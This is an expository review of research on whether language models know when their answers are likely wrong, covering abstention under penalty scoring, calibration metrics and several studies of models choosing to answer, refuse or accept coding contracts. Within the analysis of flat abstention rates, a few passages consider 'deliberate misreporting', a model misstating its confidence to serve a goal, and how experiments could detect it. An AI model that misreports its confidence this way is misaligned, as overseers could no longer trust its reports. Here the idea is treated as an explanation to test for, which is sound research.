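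A language model may not choose optimally, so the experimenter should compare these implied errors with the real ones. If a model answers a group of questions at a 50% threshold but declines them at 75%, its answers should be right between 50% and 75% of the time, provided it is calibrated and follows the rule. A model that assigned its confidence at random would also decline questions in steps, but its answers in each group would be right about 62% of the time. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for choosing correctly at every stated threshold. They suggest testing it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, which doesn't require the model to state any probability.

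### Comparing models at the same coverage

To test whether a model declines the right questions, an experimenter has to hold constant the number it declines. With a penalty of 9, A answers 40 questions and gets 95% right. It would get 62% right on 40 questions chosen at random. This 33-point gap at matched coverage is evidence that A's choices depend on something related to correctness.

The comparison needs an answer to every question, including those the model declined. The experimenter can get these answers with a separate prompt that forbids abstaining. But the model sometimes answers differently under that prompt, and then the experimenter is no longer judging the answer that the model decided to give or withhold. Moon repeats the comparison using only answers that did not change.

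Random choice is the lowest standard for comparison. A stricter test uses another measure of the model's confidence, such as P(True), to decline the same number of questions. Moon counts the right answers among the questions the model declined, subtracts the number among those the other measure would have declined, and divides by the number of abstentions. Suppose a model has A's information but declines 30 questions at random. It gives up about 18.6 right answers, whereas declining the 30 questions it was least confident about would have given up 6. The difference is 0.42 right answers per abstention, because the model has a usable confidence signal but doesn't use it to choose which questions to decline.

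Comparing models at matched coverage doesn't help when a model answers everything or nothing. At 100% coverage A, B and C all have 62% accuracy, and at 0% there is nothing to score. The experimenter could try intermediate penalties, but B would still answer either every question or none, and C never declines any. The experimenter therefore can't measure how well B or C ranks its answers from their choices alone.

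### Questions answered only at the higher threshold

A model's decisions can also contradict each other. For example, it might decline a question when the threshold is 50% but answer the same question when the threshold is 90%. Under the rule, the first decision implies that it puts its chance of being right at 50% or less, and the second implies more than 90%. The monotonicity check counts such reversals, which a model following the rule with fixed estimates should never produce.

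Totals can hide these reversals. If a model declines 30 questions at the lower threshold and 40 at the higher one, the total has moved in the right direction. But at the higher threshold, the model might answer 15 of the 30 questions it declined at the lower one. The experimenter therefore has to compare the decisions question by question.

Passing the check shows little, because B and C both pass it. Failing it is evidence that the model isn't following the rule with fixed estimates, but some reversals can have other explanations. If a model abstains on a question 30% of the time regardless of the threshold, it will abstain at the lower threshold and answer at the higher one in 21% of paired trials (0.3 × 0.7). Running the same threshold twice gives a baseline for this noise. A model that always picks its most probable next token avoids this random variation, but small changes in the prompt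 can still change its decision. Moon also warns that the stated threshold might change the model's estimates, in which case a reversal doesn't show that the model misapplied the rule.

### From changed behaviour to knowledge

Suppose a model declines 10% of questions when the penalty is 1 and 50% when it is 9. This increase alone doesn't show that the model knew which of its answers were doubtful. That conclusion also depends on several premises, each of which can be false even when abstention rises.

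The test works only if the model understands the scoring rule. A prompt that warns of severe penalties may make the model more cautious whatever the size of the penalty, just as a request to "be careful" might. To check for this, the experimenter can keep the wording constant and vary only the size of the penalty across several values. It also helps to ask the model what a student should do under the same rule, although a model with a fixed habit can answer that correctly and still ignore the rule in its own answers.

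An experimenter should offer the abstention reply in the same words at every penalty, including when there is no penalty. If only the high-penalty prompt mentions "I don't know", the mention itself may cause the abstentions. In Moon's tests, a line naming the abstention reply had a much larger effect than the threshold.

The change in stakes must also have caused the change in response. Two runs can differ because of random sampling or an incidental feature of the prompt, such as the digit 9. Repeated runs measure the variation from sampling, and a control prompt with the same digit in an irrelevant place, perhaps as a question number, can test whether the digit matters. Chance is a less likely explanation if abstention rises steadily over five or six penalty levels than if it rises between two.

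The model's beliefs must stay fixed across the conditions. A higher penalty might lower its confidence in everything, which would increase abstention without changing the criterion. It might also lead a reasoning model to work longer and find better answers, which could improve sensitivity. Choices alone can't always separate these possibilities. In a study of monkeys choosing between options with unequal rewards, *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* describes the effect of reward as a shift in the criterion, but notes that an opposite shift in the evidence could produce the same choices. Experimenters can also ask the model for its confidence at each penalty. Wang and colleagues did this and found that stated confidence hardly moved, but they acknowledge that it may differ from what the model's decisions depend on.

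Even if all this holds, the model could be B, which responds correctly to the stakes but has no information about individual answers. The last premise is that the model's signal ranks its answers by how likely they are to be correct. The experimenter can test this at matched coverage, by comparing the answers selected using the signal with other selections of the same size. They should be more accurate than a random selection and than one based on which questions other models get right. Otherwise, the signal may only reflect which questions are generally hard.

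### From unchanged behaviour to ignorance

The opposite inference is weaker. If abstention stays the same when the penalty rises, the model may still have had some idea which answers were doubtful, and C shows why.

The inference again requires that the model understands the rule and can abstain. It also requires that a model with the information would have responded to the stakes. The experimenter has to assume this when abstention stays flat, whereas a rise in abstention is an observed response whose cause can be investigated. A partial check is to see whether the same points affect a different choice. If the penalty changes how the model gambles on a coin toss but not whether it answers questions, the flat abstention can't be explained by the model ignoring the points altogether.

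A change in penalty should change which questions a model declines only if some of its confidence values fall between the old and new thresholds. Raising the penalty from 3 to 9 moves the threshold from 75% to 90%, and A has no answers in that range, so it correctly declines the same 60 questions both times. An experimenter who tested only those penalties would see no response from A, even though it is the best-informed model in the example. A model whose confidence was below 50% on every answer would also be right to decline everything at both penalties.

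An overconfident model can cause the same confusion. Suppose model D ranks its answers as A does but inflates the three confidence levels to 99%, 93% and 60%. With a penalty of 1, it answers everything. With a penalty of 9, it declines only the last 30 questions, gets 56 right and 14 wrong, and scores −70. If its lowest level were 91% instead of 60%, it would answer everything in both cases and look exactly like C. Yet D applies the rule correctly to its own estimates, which are poorly calibrated. None of the five explanations quite fits it, and correcting its confidence against past results would fix the problem without changing how it makes decisions.

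If a model's abstention rate doesn't change with the incentive, an experimenter can conclude that at least one step in responding to the incentive failed, but not that the model lacked information about its own limits. Evidence of ignorance has to come from other tests, such as whether the model fails to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct across several formats and several measures, including measures of its internal states.

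### What the five explanations predict

The table compares the explanations on tests of this kind. "Training on the score" means training the model with the penalty score as its reward, then testing it on new questions. Within a column, cells with the same letter can give the same result.

| | Abstention as the penalty rises | Accuracy at matched coverage | Stated confidence | Internal signal | Training on the score |
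|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Flat, or from none to all at once (x) | No better than random (x) | Does not rank answers (x) | None | Changes how many questions it declines, not how well it picks them |
| Inaccessible information | Flat, or from none to all at once (x) | No better than random (x) | Does not rank answers (x) | Ranks answers (x) | Choices may come to follow the threshold (x) |
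| Misapplied rule | Moves too little, too much or the wrong way | Better than random | Ranks answers (y) | Ranks answers (x) | Choices come to follow the threshold (x) |
| Fixed habit | Flat (x) | No comparison possible while it answers everything | Ranks answers (y) | Ranks answers (x) | Choices come to follow the threshold (x) |
| Deliberate misreporting | Whatever serves the goal | Whatever serves the goal | Changes with the consequences of the report | Ranks answers (x) | Improves where honesty pays, perhaps not elsewhere |

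The first two cells for deliberate misreporting have no letter because a model that misreports deliberately can produce any of the other results in those columns. Flat abstention is therefore compatible with at least four of the five explanations. It is also compatible with the fifth, a misapplied rule, if the rule changes the model's choices too little to notice.

The first three columns cover everything the model writes or chooses, and the expected results there are the same whether the information is missing or inaccessible. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to look inside the model or retrain it. Retraining is the less direct test because it can supply the information it is meant to reveal. After thousands of graded questions, a model might learn that it usually gets dates wrong and decline more questions about them, even if it had no such signal before. Harding and Sharadin's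 point that the retrained model is a new model also applies here.

A misapplied rule and a fixed habit are easier to tell apart. A model that misjudges the threshold should still stop answering if the penalty is large enough, and it will probably give the hypothetical student bad advice. A model with a fixed habit should give the student good advice but keep answering questions itself.

An experimenter can test for deliberate misreporting by changing only the consequences of the report, as in the earlier example of the rival system. If the model states higher confidence when it could lose the question to a rival, but its internal signal doesn't change, missing information can't explain the difference, because the model had the same information both times. A learned habit could still explain it, if people in the training data tend to sound more confident when they mention a rival.

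## Raising the stated penalty for wrong answers

In 2025 and 2026, three groups of researchers wrote scoring rules like these into prompts and counted how often models declined to answer. Two groups' results seem to conflict. One found that models hardly changed how often they abstained, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points, while the other found that leading models abstained more as the stakes rose.

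Such scores are easier to interpret when compared with the scores for answering everything and for declining everything. A model that declines questions at random will, on average, score between the two. To score clearly above both with the same answers, it has to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong. In the earlier example, Model A scored above both at each penalty, while Model B, which could not tell which of its answers were more likely to be wrong, only matched the higher of the two.

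### The same decision with questions and with boxes

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models four-option multiple-choice questions from MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU (57 school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology). The prompt stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal (always zero), and told the model to score as high as possible. The model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a letter from A to D, or N to refuse.

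Some payoffs penalized errors heavily. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 8, which sets the threshold for answering at 89%. Under other payoffs, a right answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong one lost only 1. A model should never refuse under those payoffs, because even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also tested the decision without a question to answer. The prompt described four boxes, one of which held a prize, and offered the same payoffs for opening a box. The chance of success was clearly 25%, so the model didn't need subject knowledge or an estimate of its own reliability. The table shows how often three of the models refused in each task, according to a later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*.

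| Points for right / wrong | 0 / −1 | 1 / −8 | 1 / −4 | 4 / −1 | 8 / −1 | 1 / 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 100% | 89% | 80% | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, GPQA questions | 7% | 6% | 4% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, boxes | 99% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA questions | 42% | 22% | 16% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, boxes | 93% | 97% | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
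| Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPQA questions | 6% | 5% | 4% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, boxes | 98% | 99% | 99% | 8% | 5% | 0% |

The clearest evidence is in the first column, where a right answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, so a model with any doubt should refuse. GPT-4o refused only 7% of the GPQA questions, though it gets only about half of them right. It doesn't need to know which answers are wrong to make the best choice, so missing information can't explain this by itself. Either the model was certain of nearly every answer or it wasn't following the scoring rule.

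The box task shows that these models can respond to a stated penalty. They almost always refused to open a box when opening it lost points on average, and hardly ever refused when it gained points. So they were neither ignoring the points altogether nor simply cautious about gambling.

The models' written reasoning suggests where the process failed. In a sample of 100 outputs, the models calculated an expected score in 95 of the box problems but in only 4 of the multiple-choice questions. All four calculations were correct. In the other 96 multiple-choice outputs, the models judged the risk by intuition, which sometimes leaned against answering. In one example, a model put its confidence at 95% when an error cost 8 points. Answering would have gained 0.55 points on average, but the model wrote that the possible loss outweighed the gain. If the written reasoning reflects how the model decided,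 it misapplied the rule and was too cautious.

### Splitting the task into three prompts

Wu and colleagues then divided the task into three steps: answer the question, estimate the chance that the answer was right, and work out whether giving it would raise the expected score. Listing all the steps in a single prompt hardly helped. Another version used three separate prompts and passed the result of each to the next. The first prompt asked the question without a scoring rule, so any gain over answering everything had to come from declining the right questions. The table gives the average points per question when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8.

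| | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no rule stated | 0.15 | −0.12 | −3.34 |
| GPT-4o, rule stated | 0.16 | −0.08 | −3.21 |
| GPT-4o, three prompts | 0.48 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Mean of six models, no rule stated | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Mean of six models, rule stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Mean of six models, three prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored well above the two simple policies on MedQA and MMLU once they had three prompts. These models could estimate, at least roughly, which of their answers were likely to be wrong, but they made almost no use of that estimate when they had only the scoring rule. The estimate may have reflected which questions are hard for everybody, but even that would have been enough to earn the extra points.

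This result fits the misapplied-rule explanation well. The models could compute an expected score and could produce a useful estimate, but they didn't combine the two in one reply. Wu and colleagues describe this as a failure to compose separate skills.

A fixed habit fits the MedQA and MMLU results too. The last of the three prompts asks for a decision about an answer that already exists, so a habit of answering whatever question comes up might not apply. GPT-4o-mini's results on GPQA give this reading some support. Its score rose from −4.33 with one prompt to −0.97 with three. With three prompts it calculated an expected score in only about 10% of its outputs, so most of the improvement can't have come from writing out the arithmetic. Separating the decision from the question seems to have helped in itself.

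The GPQA results are much weaker evidence of self-knowledge. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 4 or 8 points, all six models still scored below zero with three prompts, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, improved a good deal but also stayed below zero.

GPT-4o's GPQA scores show how a large gain can come from very little information. With three prompts, it scored −0.05 when the penalty for an error was 8 points but −1.12 when the penalty was only 4. A lighter penalty should not lower the score of a model that chooses well. GPT-4o probably put its confidence at around 85% for most answers, which is above the 80% threshold for the lighter penalty and below the 89% threshold for the heavier one. It would then have answered most questions under the lighter penalty and declined nearly all of them under the heavier one,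 much as Model B did. GPT-4o did calculate the expected score in 98% of its GPQA outputs under the heavier penalty, so it was applying the rule, but its confidence estimates seem to have carried little information about individual questions.

The split also hurt performance when the penalty for errors was small. Models still refused some questions they should have guessed on, and the six-model average on GPQA fell from 0.35 to 0.30 when a right answer earned 4 points and an error lost 1. Wu and colleagues recommend leaving out the option to refuse in such cases.

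### Penalties of up to 100 points

Wang and colleagues raised the penalty much further in a test called RiskEval. A right answer earned 1 point and an error lost up to 100, and at that maximum the confidence threshold for answering is 99%. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on three question sets of very different difficulty: 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of expert-level problems), the GPQA Diamond set, and 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

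The prompt described the model as "a careful expert test-taker", listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "ABSTAIN", and asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. Only the size of the penalty changed between conditions. The prompt never stated the confidence threshold, so the model had to work out that, with a penalty of 10, it should answer only if it was at least 91% confident.

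Abstention rates and stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose. The results were almost the same with a second version of the prompt, which told models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. Answering nearly everything was often reasonable on GSM8K, where most of the models got nearly all the problems right, but it lost a great many points on Humanity's Last Exam.

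Wang and colleagues measured the mismatch between confidence and choice in two ways. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that agree with the threshold when a model's stated confidence is treated as its chance of being right. For example, if a model states 80% confidence and answers under a penalty of 10, the decision is inconsistent because the threshold is about 91%. Normalized regret measures the size of the mistake as the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold, which is about 0.11 in this example. Consistent decisions have zero regret, and the measure is averaged over all questions.

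Wang and colleagues then overrode the model's decisions to answer or abstain after the fact, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached the threshold. The table shows the results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The researchers divided each score by one plus the penalty to make scores comparable across penalties.

| | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Score from own choices | Corrected score |
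|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Both measures of mismatch use the model's stated confidence even when it is inaccurate, so a model can do well on them without good judgment. Qwen3-Next Thinking has the highest consistency and the lowest regret in the table, mainly because its stated confidence was almost 100% for answers that were mostly wrong. On GSM8K at the same penalties, the small model Gemma 3n had an average stated confidence of 99.8% and its decisions were 98% consistent, but it scored −0.106.

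### Do the corrected scores show that the models knew?

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often "know" their own uncertainty but fail to turn it into good decisions. They point to the large gains from the correction. For example, it raised GPT-5-nano's score by 0.685 using only the model's own stated confidence.

But every corrected score on Humanity's Last Exam at these penalties, including those of the four models not in the table, is below the zero a model would have earned by declining every question. A model can therefore gain a lot from the correction even if it cannot tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. If it wrote "50%" after every answer, the correction would count them all as declined and raise its score to zero.

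Something close to this happened with GPT-5-nano on GPQA Diamond. Its average stated confidence was about 68%, well below the thresholds, and its decisions to answer or decline matched what the thresholds implied only 0.5% of the time. The correction therefore changed almost all its responses to abstentions, and the score rose from −0.274 to 0.000. The gain shows that GPT-5-nano's choices didn't follow its stated confidence, but it isn't evidence that this confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones.

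Three models scored above zero on GPQA Diamond: Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini at 0.007, and DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking at 0.002. These scores are larger than they look, because a perfect score at a penalty of 10 is only 0.09. Still, they are slightly better than declining every question, and at such high penalties a few more wrong answers could put them below zero.

A negative corrected score doesn't show ignorance either. Model D in the earlier example ranked its answers as well as Model A but inflated its confidence, and it also lost points when it followed the threshold. Gemini 3 Flash may be a real case. Wang and colleagues report its area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), which is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the experimenter discards more and more of the least confident ones. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, this average should equal the model's overall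 accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash had an AUARC of 0.533 on Humanity's Last Exam, but its overall accuracy was probably about 39%, judging from its confidence and calibration error. Its confidence therefore seems to have ranked its answers better than chance, although it was far too high.

The same rough estimate for GPT-4.1-mini gives an accuracy of about 7% and an AUARC of 0.049, so ranking its answers by confidence worked no better than chance. The claim that models know but don't act therefore fits some models on this exam much better than others. The evidence for it is how well their confidence ranks their answers, not the gain from the correction.

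In one case, a model's stated confidence was a worse guide than its choice to answer. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano stated 81% confidence on average but was right about 97% of the time. Under the threshold rule, it should have declined most of the problems at penalties of 10 and above, but it answered them and scored slightly more than it would have with the correction. This fits Wang and colleagues' caveat about relying on stated confidence.

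### Stated thresholds on short factual questions

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues, tested more capable models with easier instructions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each received all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The prompt offered credit for abstaining equal to the threshold of 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% (corresponding to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9), so a model could compare its confidence directly with the credit.

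In all but one case, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Part of the increase from 0% to 50% may come from a change of wording, because the prompt for the 0% threshold told models never to abstain. The other three thresholds shared one template, so the increases from 50% upwards are better evidence that the models responded to the stakes.

The scores at a penalty of 1 show that the models didn't abstain at random. The second column of the table lists what each model would have scored if it had kept its answers from when it was told to guess.

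| | Accuracy when told to guess | Score at penalty 1 if it answered everything | Actual score at penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | −0.08 | 0.14 |

All four models beat both simple policies, though Gemini 3 Pro did so only narrowly. Unless the penalty also improved their answers, they must have declined questions that they were more likely to get wrong.

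At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero, so fewer than 75% and 90% of the answers they gave were right, respectively. The models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, as people did in the signal detection experiment described earlier. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. They may be right, but a model would also lose points on average if it gave answers that it accurately judged 60% likely to be correct. The experiment didn't ask the models how confident they were, so it can't show whether they overestimated their accuracy or misapplied the scoring rule.

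In another condition, each model answered the question twice, compared the two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This raised every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.46 to 0.55. Disagreement between answers is a sign of doubt, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays. But it appeared only after a second attempt, so the model may not have had access to it when it first answered.

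A smaller comparison in the same article helps explain the earlier SimpleQA results for OpenAI's small models. When the prompt gave no scoring rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. When the prompt told it to guess, it declined only 1.5% but still got just 21.8% right. If its original answers stayed the same, it got about 9% of the newly answered questions right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. So GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. This is good evidence that its abstentions depended on something related to correctness, although it was following an instruction to guess, not weighing a penalty.

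### Why the results differ

On SimpleQA, a sentence or two in the prompt moved GPT-5-mini from declining most questions to declining almost none. The model was also tested in RiskEval, where Wang and colleagues attribute the flat abstention rates to a deep tendency to answer that simple prompt changes cannot easily override. The SimpleQA result makes that explanation less convincing. For this model at least, the cause must lie partly in the questions or the prompt.

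The wording of RiskEval's prompt is a plausible cause. Both versions included a request for the model's "best answer", even when the penalty for an error was 100 points. On SimpleQA, an instruction to guess almost eliminated GPT-5-mini's abstentions, and a request for a best answer might have a similar but milder effect. RiskEval had no version without the phrase, so this explanation is untested. Moon also points to other studies in which how the prompt offered abstention mattered more than the size of the penalty.

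The models in RiskEval also had to work out the threshold from the penalty, whereas those tested on SimpleQA could read it from the credit for abstaining. This difference probably matters less, because Kalai and colleagues found similar performance when they tried error penalties in a small additional test.

The questions also differ. SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, and a model may be able to detect that it has only a vague association with a name or date. Many problems in Humanity's Last Exam need a chain of reasoning, and a chain with one wrong step can look as convincing as a correct one. This may make it harder for a model to identify which answers to withhold.

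Some of the difference comes from the models. When the payoff changed from −4 to one where answering could earn nothing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals on GPQA rose from 16% to 42%, while GPT-4o's rose from 4% to 7% on the same questions and prompts. So if one model's refusals barely rise, that is weak evidence about another model, even one released in the same year.

The experiments also rule out different explanations. On SimpleQA, the four large models changed their choices with the stakes, which rules out a completely fixed habit there. They also chose well enough at a penalty of 1 to rule out a complete lack of information. A misapplied rule and inflated confidence remain possible. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MedQA and MMLU, the results from Wu and colleagues' three prompts are evidence against missing and inaccessible information, but a misapplied rule and a fixed habit both remain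 possible.

Of the three experiments, RiskEval leaves the most explanations open. Missing information alone can't explain why a model answered hard exam questions at a penalty of 100, because a model that knew only that it gets most such questions wrong should have declined them all. The model must also have been greatly overconfident or have failed to follow the rule. GPT-5-nano stated about 51% confidence on average when the thresholds were above 90%, so judging by its stated confidence, it failed to follow the rule. It may also have lacked information about its individual answers. None of the three experiments tested for deliberate misreporting, because none varied whether a model had anything to gain by misstating its confidence.

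All three experiments used models released by early 2026, and their results may not hold for newer models, which differ widely in how readily they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, the Claude models between 36.1% and 48.5%, and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. These are baseline rates, not responses to a rising penalty. They also don't show much about whether the models abstained on the right questions. When the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for two of the eight models.

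Testing newer models with a penalty would also require a wide enough range of thresholds. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses questions with the right option removed. Its prompts offer 4 points for a right answer and deduct 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one, so the thresholds are only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that mistakenly had 50% confidence in one of the remaining options would be following the rule if it answered at all three thresholds.

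## Comparing what a model says about itself with what it chooses

Suppose a model can take a programming job that pays $1 if its code works and costs it $1 if the code fails. It takes the job and fails. If it had put its chance of success at 80%, taking the job made sense and the mistake was in the estimate. If it had said 30%, the estimate may have been fine, and the mistake was taking the job despite it.

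An experimenter who sees only the choice cannot distinguish these cases. One way to distinguish them is to ask the model for a self-assessment in one condition, observe a choice that should depend on that assessment in another, and compare the two. This takes many jobs, because a model that correctly estimates an 80% chance of success will still fail one job in five on average.

### Contracts worth a dollar

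Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, put models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families in almost exactly this position, using Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 tasks in a single attempt, then attempted the tasks in separate conversations. The researchers switched off reasoning in the reasoning models, which could otherwise have solved a task in their hidden working before making a prediction.

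Every model overestimated its success rate, although the prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. Most still ranked the tasks by their chance of success better than random guessing would. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at ranking them than weaker ones. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank the tasks better, but most Claude models still ranked them less well than several models from other families.

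In the second experiment, the model received nine contracts in a row. For each one, it estimated its likelihood of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, learned whether the code had passed, and gained or lost $1. The earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the conversation. Half of the tasks were ones the model could solve, so accepting every contract and declining every contract both earned nothing on average. A model that predicted its success perfectly would make $4.50 over nine contracts.

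To use the same contracts for nearly all the models, Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. A model could therefore earn the full $4.50 by recognising which tasks are hard for models in general, without knowing anything specific about itself. This makes a profit weak evidence of self-knowledge, and makes it more surprising that some models earned so little.

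Models differed in how they responded to failure. GPT-4.1 kept predicting success about as often as before, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective and by the fifth contract accepted about half of the offers, which is the right proportion. Its profits rose, as did those of the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. These models' ability to rank the tasks improved only slightly, so most of the gain came from accepting fewer contracts. In signal detection terms, their criterion changed much more than their sensitivity. They may have changed partly because the prompt told them to treat an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence. Even after nine contracts, every model predicted success more than half the time.

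### Confidence during a long task

A model might judge its chances of completing a task better once it has started work. Barkan and colleagues tested this with ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model must fix a reported problem in real software. The model could run up to 70 commands, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. High estimates earned no reward, and the prompt told the model that the test measured its estimates, not its success.

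All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their ranking of the tasks. Later it also rose on tasks they went on to fail, and the ranking became worse than at the start. Only four models, all from OpenAI, ranked the tasks significantly better after finishing than after the first command. The models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, which Barkan and colleagues had not expected.

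### Did the choices follow the estimates?

Barkan and colleagues also used the contracts to check whether the models acted on their estimates. They grouped the contracts by how much profit the model had made so far, since a model might reasonably take more or less risk as its profit changes. Within each group, they found the stated likelihood that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions.

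They then used the cut-offs to work out how much each model seemed to value money. At the cut-off p, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If w is its profit so far and u(w) is the value it places on that profit, then

p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with no profit yet accepts contracts only above 70%. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives 0.7 + 0.3·u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.3, meaning that losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense, which helps explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined so many more contracts when its stated confidence had fallen only a little. If the cut-off is high, a small fall in confidence can take many contracts below it.

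Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their likelihood estimates, and went wrong because those estimates were too high. If the models had misapplied the rule, their choices should have disagreed with their stated likelihoods, and if they had a fixed habit of accepting, they should have accepted even when they gave a low likelihood. The models behaved more like Model D in the earlier example, which followed the threshold rule but was overconfident.

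The test is easier to pass than it sounds, though. Barkan and colleagues fitted the cut-off to each model's own decisions, so a model that accepted every contract would pass perfectly with a cut-off of zero. They also count it as a sign of rationality that u rises with profit, but the equation guarantees this. It can be rearranged as

p·[u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p)·[u(w) − u(w − 1)]

so if one extra dollar has positive value, every other dollar must too, for any cut-off between 0 and 100%.

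A more serious problem is that the model gave the likelihood and the decision in one reply, with the likelihood first. It could read its own "90%" before writing "yes", so the two could match even if the model had no real estimate. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that the stated number may not be the confidence that guides the decision. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring confidence in a first phase where the model cannot abstain.

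These results seem to contradict RiskEval, where Wang and colleagues found that models kept answering however confident they said they were. Part of the conflict comes from definitions, because Wang and colleagues compared each decision with the threshold implied by the penalty. A model that always answers fails that comparison at high penalties, although it would pass if the cut-off were fitted instead. But the behaviour differs too, since a model that answers at 51% confidence when an error loses 100 points is not averse to risk.

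Barkan and colleagues never varied the payoffs, so their results don't show whether the cut-off would move with the stakes. They also cast the model as a contractor deciding whether to take a job before starting it, and contractors ordinarily turn down some work. RiskEval instead asked a test-taker for its best answer. Models may act on an estimate more easily when they make the decision separately from answering the question, as Wu and colleagues' results with three prompts also suggest.

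### Asking for the belief and the choice separately

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of the shared reply by using separate conversations. In one, they gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease. In the other, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They tested beliefs about patients, but the method would also work for a model's beliefs about itself.

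The researchers tested two conditions that should hold for almost any agent that acts on its stated probability, so they did not have to assume that the model wanted points or money. The agent's choices should shift in a consistent direction as the probability rises, and the probability should reflect everything relevant that the agent knows. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability of disease for two groups of patients but diagnoses the disease in only one of them, and that group turns out to be ill more often. The model's choices then reflected information that its stated probability left out.

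The models mostly passed the first test and failed the second. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choice added some information about the patient. Giving that choice to a separate program that predicted the disease reduced the program's squared error by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for the other three, though for two of those three the data were also consistent with no reduction.

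A model's choices can contain information that its reports lack even if the model isn't holding anything back. If each reply is a noisy reading of the same underlying estimate, two replies will be more informative than one. Smolin and Wilder (2026) built this idea into their method in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked nine models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Three of the questions asked for a probability in some form, and the other 13 asked for a decision. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, estimated from some of a model's replies, could predict the rest.

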